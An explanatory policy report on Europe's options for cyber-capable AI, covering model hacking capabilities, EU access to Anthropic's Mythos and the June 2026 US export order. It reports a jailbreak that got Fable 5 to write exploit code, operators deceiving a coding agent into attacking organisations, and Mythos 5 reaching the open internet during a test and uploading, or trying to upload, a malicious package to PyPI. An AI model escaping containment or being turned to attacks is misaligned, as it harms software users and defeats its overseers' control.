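# Whether Europe should build its own AI for cyber defence, and what regulators can do without pre-release access

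## What cyber-capable AI can do and who controls it

Cyber-capable AI can find, exploit or repair software flaws with little human help. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, do this best, and companies in the United States and China make almost all of them. This became a practical problem for Europe (here the European Union, its member states and the United Kingdom) in 2026. EU authorities waited months for a chance to test one such model, Claude Mythos, and in June an American order led its maker, Anthropic, to switch off its newest models for all customers worldwide. European governments now have to decide whether to build such AI themselves, for defence or for attack. Their regulators have to work out what they can do when foreign companies and a foreign government decide who sees a model first.

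### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse software, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, runs firewalls and other critical equipment. For 27 years it had a vulnerability that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model, found the vulnerability in early 2026. The document announces a programme that gives chosen organisations access to Mythos for defensive work.

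Finding software vulnerabilities used to depend on a few skilled people, helped by automated tools that typically feed a program large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it fails. A language model reads the code and reasons about where its assumptions break. In FFmpeg, which many applications use to play video, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

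The next step is developing an exploit, where the model's makers saw the larger change. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into small building blocks of an attack and then join them into a complete one. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it chained several vulnerabilities to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

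A well-meaning finder reports a flaw privately to the people who maintain the software. For many of the flaws it found, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew without revealing the details now. AI multiplies the reports, but maintainers still have to check each one and write or approve a fix. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, an article on export controls and national AI capability, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

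AI can also help draft the patch, but publishing a patch can reveal the bug it repairs, as Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. Attackers can study what changed and target anyone who has not yet installed it. A large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public. Installation is the step AI speeds up least for defenders, because a hospital or power company must test an update and schedule an interruption to its service. In response, the FBI wants organisations to replace quarterly updates with continuous ones, Starks (2026) reported in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now talks of patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

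Defenders also use these skills. They build exploits to find out whether a flaw is dangerous, or to convince a busy maintainer that it is, and companies pay penetration testers to break into their own networks. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so a developer cannot easily remove the hacking ability without weakening the rest. Whether a request serves attack or defence depends on who is making it and whose systems it concerns. Developers have therefore turned to structured access, which lets approved users work with a restricted model under set conditions without receiving the model itself. Whoever sets those conditions also decides which defenders can use the model.

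Attackers already have access to some cyber-capable AI. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign whose operators had deceived Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski note that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, that the model invented results its operators had to check by hand, and that the AI-run campaigns observed by the time they wrote had exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They conclude that AI does not yet give attackers a way into systems whose basic security is sound.

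### How fast the capability is growing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had discovered serious vulnerabilities by the thousand, that all the major operating systems and browsers had some of them, and that the model had needed no human steering to find nearly all of them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such claims, and many of the flaws had to stay secret until somebody fixed them. But the maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux patched the flaws that Anthropic described publicly, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, ran its own tests of the model.

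AISI also publishes the most carefully documented trend. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a hacking task the model can complete alone with 80 per cent reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need, based on timed experts for a little over a third of the tasks and estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

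In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which means it would nearly triple in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which means almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were then well above even this faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of even faster growth.

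The estimate has weaknesses. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test was nearly too easy to measure its limits. AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which keeps results comparable but understates what models can do with more tokens. Still, the pre-Mythos estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and other groups get similar results by other methods. Data from the research non-profit METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software tasks in general. A Lyptus Research study covered by The Decoder found a doubling every 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, using a laxer standard of 50 per cent reliability. AISI does not offer its curve as a forecast, but if the pace held, the length of task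 that models can complete would grow about 34-fold during a two-year public procurement.

Short exercises are nearly exhausted, so the newest evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to attack. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in, and it followed many of the practices that defenders recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. Its fastest run took 5 hours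 and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

AISI had switched off the safeguards that the public version has. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular, a private evaluation company, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the earlier of the two models could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. Even so, Woodward and Rogoyski's view that sound basic security keeps AI out looks less convincing than it did, because Zero Energy was a reasonably well-secured network and the models found routes its builders had not put there.

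### Mythos, Fable and their makers

Anthropic sells its strongest model both as Mythos, which is restricted, and as Fable, which is generally available. In Fable 5, the first generally available version, separate AI systems screened each request and passed those they judged risky, including most hacking questions, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said requests were passed on in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and admitted that some of them were harmless.

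| Release in 2026 | Version | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Organisations in Project Glasswing | $25 / $125 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone | $10 / $50 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing members, later selected biology researchers | $10 / $50 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Everyone | $10 / $50 |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences | – |
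| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Everyone | $8 / $40 |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that apply and pass verification | $8 / $40 |

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covers the September release, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) covers the current one. The June suspension, which followed the American order, interrupted the series of releases shortly after version 5 appeared. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a broader verification programme with three tiers of access.

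Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to everyone, with a filter, only two months after deciding to keep Mythos Preview from the public. An outside authority therefore has to assess how well the filter works as well as what the model can do.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American. Most of the companies behind the leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese, such as Moonshot and Alibaba. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills.

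### Who does what in Europe

No European institution can both regulate AI developers and buy from them for its own armed forces and intelligence agencies, as the American government can. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Act places extra duties on the most capable models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties, and its powers include requesting access to a model. The Commission also funds research and invests in technology companies through the European Innovation Council Fund.

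ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises and coordinates but does not enforce the AI Act. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives it a part in drafting guidance on structured access. The plan also gives ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, a part in running a platform where public bodies and infrastructure operators can try out AI for defence.

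National governments do most of the operational work. Agencies such as France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI help protect government networks, handle serious incidents and oversee the security of essential companies. Armed forces and intelligence services break into other people's systems where a state has given them that task. The EU's founding treaty makes national security solely the responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The United Kingdom is outside both the treaty and the Act. It has its own AI tester, AISI, and its own cyber agency, the NCSC, which is part of the signals intelligence service GCHQ.

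No single body can decide whether "Europe" should build cyber-capable AI. The Commission can help finance a model for defence and coordinate its use, but the 27 member states and the United Kingdom each decide whether to build one for attack, and each has its own budget, secrets and view of its neighbours. EU institutions cannot order a joint project, so one would need the agreement of the governments involved.

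### Building, seeing and the four layers of sovereignty

A government can find out what an AI model can do without building one of its own. The best way is through pre-release access, which lets an outside body test a model before it is generally available. Britain has no frontier model of its own, but AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, before OpenAI released it. Having its own model doesn't tell a government what other models can do. A ministry could run a capable model on its own machines and still know nothing about the stronger one that an American company will launch next week. Testing a model also doesn't bring the right to use it, so testers may get a few days with a system that their country's banks and power companies never receive.

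A capability is sovereign if a state or the EU can keep using it without the consent of another state or a foreign company. Sovereignty comes in degrees, because an AI system depends on at least four layers and a foreign party can control any of them.

Chips are the lowest layer that AI depends on. American firms design most of the processors that train and run large models, and a Taiwanese company manufactures the most advanced ones, so even a wholly European model would today depend on imported hardware. A cut in supply would first prevent Europe from adding computing capacity, while machines already installed would keep working.

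Training, which turns chips, data and scarce expertise into a new model, is the most expensive layer. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that training a leading model costs between two and three and a half times as much each year as it did the year before. They think only a handful of states could keep up with the leaders. If a country trained one good model and then stopped, that model would quickly become outdated.

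A model's weights are its trained parameters, in effect the finished model as a file. Anyone who holds a copy can keep using the model whatever its maker or the maker's government decides. But they cannot count on getting a newer version, and they have to check the file for anything unwelcome themselves.

Operation means running the model (inference) and controlling what data goes in and who may use it. Woodward and Rogoyski think states that could never train a frontier model could still do this. The June shutdown also took effect at this layer. Customers used Mythos and Fable through Anthropic's own service or the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, so they controlled none of the four layers. A European government that downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it in its own data centre controls the weights and the operation, but not the other two layers. A French company that trains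 its own model on American chips can control three.

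## How the EU was left out of Mythos and later got access

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer the EU access for almost eight weeks. After the offer, it took a little over three months for the EU to get access, which an American order prohibited for part of that time. The cybersecurity agency ENISA, the first EU body to work with a Mythos model, was testing one by 10 September.

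### April and May: talks without an offer

Project Glasswing began with twelve named members, all American: Anthropic, the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Broadcom and Nvidia, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software, and set aside up to $100 million in free usage. Members could search their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, so governments outside the programme could expect general lessons by July, and details of each flaw after it was fixed.

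Most cyber agencies in Europe had received nothing. POLITICO asked eight national agencies in April, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The BSI gained some insight into how Mythos Preview worked but could not test it. ENISA declined to say whether it was in contact with the company. The Commission's AI Office talked regularly with Anthropic under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but it did not answer when POLITICO asked whether those talks covered Mythos Preview or had led to access. Britain's AISI had tested the model and published its assessment within a week of the launch.

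The Commission and Anthropic held four or five meetings that spring, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank also pressed for access. On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee that her office's discussions had not led to access. Anthropic had turned down an invitation to meet members of the Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice. That month 30 members from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, asking that ENISA get access to the model, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

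### June to September: from an offer to a working model

At the end of May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to make the request in person. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

The offer was part of a larger expansion. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. The announcement does not mention ENISA, but Digital Today, a South Korean news site, relayed a Financial Times report that listed ENISA and NATO among the new members. The report also listed France, Germany, Italy,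 Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium and Sweden among the countries.

ENISA did not yet have the model when Anthropic offered access, although several news reports implied that it did. An ENISA spokesperson told reporters at the time, "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed." A few days later an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The offer was for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 until 9 June. Three days later, the American order barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

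Later accounts describe the EU as losing access it had never used. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA among the organisations that the order "cut off", but also says that Anthropic had only been in talks to give the agency access. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), published on 2 July, also says that the EU lost access within days of the offer and presumably regained it. ENISA's own statements from early June are better evidence, and they describe an offer whose terms were not yet settled. When ENISA and Anthropic met again on 18 June, the Commission would not say whether the agency would join Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. In July, Bertuzzi's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity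 plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) still described the Commission as relying on negotiated access.

The American government lifted the order on 30 June. Over the next ten weeks, the two sides negotiated how far ENISA could use the model, as Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports. On 10 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. The terms allow defensive use only, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

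By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. The Commission said ENISA did not have it. Techzine also cites an insider who said Britain's AISI had not received it either, so the restriction may not have been specific to the EU. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members to an access tier that includes Mythos 5.1. That should cover ENISA if the agency is a full member, a point the Commission declined to settle in June.

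### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI approached the EU while Anthropic's talks were stuck. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* identifies the model as GPT-5.5-Cyber. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Osborne had also begun contacting member states to help them protect public institutions, utilities and other infrastructure. The article describes an offer still under discussion, although its headline says "grants".

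By September the offer had led to access. Regnier said that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First reported offer to the EU | 30–31 May | By 11 May |
| Model on offer at that time | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
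| Newest model ENISA had on 10 September | Mythos 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Release of that model | 9 June | 3 September |
| Time from release to ENISA's access | About three months | About a week |

The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should. Astra has a public version, so ENISA could do little that a paying customer could not, unless it received a version with weaker safeguards. Anthropic has never sold Mythos 5 to the general public, but neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA is testing, as The Next Web pointed out in September. This matters because a model can look much less dangerous with its filters on than without them.

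ENISA got access to both models only after other organisations had them, so neither company gave it pre-release access. It can study what the models do and use Mythos 5 for defence, but the national agencies do not share its access. If ENISA found a serious problem in testing, the AI Office would have to act on it.

### Why the EU had to wait

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because such a model could make cyberattacks more frequent and more destructive if misused. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release, but it released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic did not explain in its announcements why EU bodies were left out, and it declined to comment when ENISA got access.

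Fear of misuse explains why Anthropic gave few users access, but not why it left out ENISA, since AISI, also a public agency, tested the model early. Anthropic's selection criterion explains more. It wanted organisations whose code many others depend on, and for most of the members it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. ENISA, an advisory body, was unlikely to qualify. But the criterion does not explain why every named launch partner was American, since European companies also write widely used software.

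A second explanation is that Anthropic wanted to avoid the EU's AI Act. Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, argues this in a commentary for CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank. The Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market, and breaches can cost up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A closed preview might avoid those duties and fines, though lawyers can dispute this. Ilves infers the motive from the incentive and cites no confirmation from Anthropic.

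This explanation does not fit Anthropic's conduct well. Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice, and in June it invited organisations from seven EU countries into Glasswing and put Fable 5 on general sale. That was less than two months before the Commission could start enforcing the Act's duties on such models. OpenAI faced the same law and approached the Commission with an offer.

The Act may even have helped the EU get access. Regnier said in May that once the enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if it needed it. ENISA got access less than six weeks after those powers took effect. The Commission has not said whether the powers played any part, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presents the tests as an examination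 under Article 55 of the Act, but that article requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their own models, and the Commission did not cite it in its statement.

American policy clearly affected the EU's access from June. The order of 12 June barred everyone abroad, including the EU, and when Washington first relaxed the order on 26 June, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to selected American companies and agencies. That month the Commission took its case to the White House. Washington also has a strategic interest in the model. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, to use Mythos in operations against adversaries. An agency that relies on undisclosed flaws has a reason to limit how many others can search for them.

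There is much less evidence of American influence in April and May. Anthropic said at the launch that it was discussing Mythos Preview with American officials, and it worked with the government before the June expansion. No public document shows that those officials objected to giving the EU access, and Anthropic made its offer to ENISA while it was in contact with them. The order was in force for 18 of the roughly 100 days between the offer and ENISA's confirmed access. Washington's influence probably outlasted the order, because Techzine reports that Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations after 30 June. In early July Anthropic was still working with the government on bringing back international partners.

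People on the EU side gave another reason, that they had no secure arrangement for using the model. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quotes a person close to the talks who said that the EU first had to set up a framework guaranteeing secure access. ENISA would probably have needed to decide who could log in, what the model could connect to during a test, and where to keep a list of unfixed flaws. The framework did not require a new data centre, because Glasswing members use the model remotely.

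On 9 September, the day before the Commission's confirmation, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during wrongly configured tests. One was Mythos 5. The Next Web says the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software that programmers download and build into their own, while BDM says it tried to. Since even the model's maker made this mistake, a developer has good reason to ask a new tester how it will contain the model.

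Britain had a body that could answer such questions, AISI. By April it had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models, three of them before their public launch. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but The Decoder reports that in late 2025 it was struggling to fill key posts, with rigid pay and hiring so slow that candidates took other jobs. According to The Next Web, the office began enforcing the AI Act with a team of 36.

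Still, the lack of a test facility cannot have ruled out access. ENISA was testing both companies' models months before the end of 2026, the deadline Virkkunen announced in July for the Commission's own test platform (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). More likely, the EU's inexperience made it an unattractive partner in April and slowed the talks once there was an offer. This inexperience and Anthropic's preference for companies with widely used code explain the first eight weeks better than fear of the AI Act does. It is unclear how much of July and August was spent on terms of use and how much on waiting for Washington.

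### What the delay cost

Nobody has published a measurement of the harm. In June The Next Web argued that each day without access left European agencies unable to check whether the flaws Mythos Preview had found affected their own systems. Glasswing's members had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but ENISA would not have received a list of them by joining in April. Membership gave an organisation the use of the model, and members shared information only as far as they were able.

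European users also benefited from Glasswing without being members. When Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, a hospital in Lyon can install the same update as one in Chicago. But EU bodies missed the chance to search software that no Glasswing member was examining, such as systems written for a single ministry or power company, and to learn first-hand what the model could do.

Officials disagreed in public about how much this mattered. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament in May that the lack of access was no "doomsday", because companies were already using less sophisticated models to find and patch flaws in their own systems. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, warned against focusing the whole discussion on one model while basic protections were still missing. Both had an interest in sounding calm because the EU did not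 have access.

ENISA (2026) partly supports their position. Its July paper on frontier AI describes sorting and fixing flaws as a bigger bottleneck than finding them. One company told the agency that it registered about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When it began using frontier AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day. An organisation in that position gains little from another model that finds flaws, unless it also helps to fix them. The paper adds that existing models can achieve comparable results when skilled experts use them.

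The delay looks more harmful because defenders gain most from a restricted model while attackers have nothing as good, and that period is short. ENISA expected open-weight models to reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months. On that estimate, the five months from the Glasswing launch to ENISA's confirmed access used up at least a third of the head start. If open-weight models trail by only four to seven months, as AISI estimated, most of it had gone. ENISA was also only one agency, and it warned in its paper that small companies might need help getting the latest models and that small manufacturers might be unable to afford AI testing of their products.

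No results from ENISA's own tests appear to be public. The agency finished the July paper before it had access to Mythos 5, and based it on discussions with national agencies, industry, open-source developers and academics. The paper calls for common EU benchmarks for such models, including standard tests on cyber ranges. European authorities and operators also hold incident reports, malware samples and records of network activity that would be valuable for training defensive AI. ENISA suggests that, with strong safeguards, this data could give Europe leverage when it negotiates to buy such systems.

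## The US export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department required the company to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer within hours. The order lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. People who want Europe to build its own frontier models now cite this episode more than any other, because one letter from an American minister had cut off whole countries.

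### From the letter to Fable's return

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said that officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

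Anthropic received Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence to provide Mythos or Fable to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details. Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it.

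Under the order, a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, so it also covered, for example, a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, and some of Anthropic's own staff. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models stayed available, so European customers lost the strongest system but could still use Claude Opus 4.8.

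Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration as the jailbreak, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but if its finding is correct, blocking this jailbreak only denied foreign attackers what they could already get from a Chinese supplier.

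On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff, from the controls on Mythos 5 only, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Glasswing members | Everyone |
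| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | Listed American organisations | No customers |
| From 1 July | Listed American organisations, with others to follow | Everyone, with a stricter filter |

The new filter stops the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic promised the American government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, computing power for the testers' research, and its reports on attackers before publication. It made no such promises to European governments, although users in Europe had also lost access.

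### How export law reached a running service

Earlier export controls on AI covered the transfer of chips and model weights. From October 2022 the United States restricted shipments of advanced chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. A European who uses Mythos sends text to a server and gets text back, without receiving any chips or weights.

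Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might try to control. The model's weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees and hardly anyone else. Commerce could also treat certain outputs, such as a working exploit, as "technology" needed for a cyberattack. Lutnick chose the third and broadest option, which is to control any use of the model.

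Commerce had long taken the opposite view of remote use. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau said using cloud software from abroad was not an export if the user received no underlying software or technology. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give Commerce power over remote access. The members who voted for it evidently thought the department lacked that power.

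Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. Commerce often sends such letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains. The department had not previously used one to bar every foreigner from a product that had no export controls the day before.

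Commerce cited two legal grounds for the order. The first was a power in a 2018 law to place interim controls on emerging technologies, which Commerce had never used, according to an export control expert quoted by the Miami Herald. The second was a rule against diverting goods to military intelligence services in specified countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give some factual basis for fearing such diversion, but finds no precedent for requiring licences for Canadians or Germans on that basis. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a new assessment of the diversion risk, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not concede that Commerce had lacked the power to impose them.

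### What rules apply now

Nobody currently needs an American export licence to use Mythos or Fable. The US government now relies mainly on reviewing models before release, under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

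The arrangement is formally voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or prior approval. But on 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and gave the government their names, although no export letter forced it to. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

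Anthropic's experience supports that judgement. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the company gave the government a preview of its model and worked with officials to reduce the risks. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that officials had approved Fable's release. But Lutnick sent his letter three days after the release. A developer that has seen this will think hard before refusing a request.

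The White House completed the detailed framework in August and was still keeping it secret in mid-October. It applies to closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks, but not to open ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nobody outside the process knows whether foreign governments can be among the "trusted partners" who get a model early, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether developers may share models with foreign governments at all. OpenAI let Britain's AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra in November before its release, though the EU has no comparable example. If the framework covers that model, as seems likely, it does not bar all sharing with foreign governments.

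Commerce has since issued a public rule on remote access to chips rather than to models. Since 19 November, advanced chips have required a licence if they are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the same rule deleted the export category for model weights. The rule can affect a European data centre with large Chinese customers, but it does not restrict Europeans' own use of American models. It has a numerical threshold and a 60-day public comment period, protections that foreign users of American models do not have.

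### The dependence argument

French politicians reacted to the order in similar terms. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the 2027 presidential election, called the order a "wake-up call". Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, made the same point about Europe's technology as a whole. In Britain, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that the country's AI capability was now the central question for its defence.

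Woodward and Rogoyski argue that losing access to a frontier model differs from an ordinary supplier failure because it can happen faster than any government can buy a replacement, and because the supplier cannot legally restore access. Customers usually have no claim for compensation. Buying through several cloud companies did not help in June, because the order bound Anthropic itself and the models disappeared from every cloud at once. The US government had published no criteria, so no ally could have known in advance how to avoid losing access.

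They also point out that a government can restore access selectively and ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. Attackers can use open-weight models or obtain ordinary accounts under false pretences. A country could therefore lose the best tools for defence while attackers keep tools that are nearly as good.

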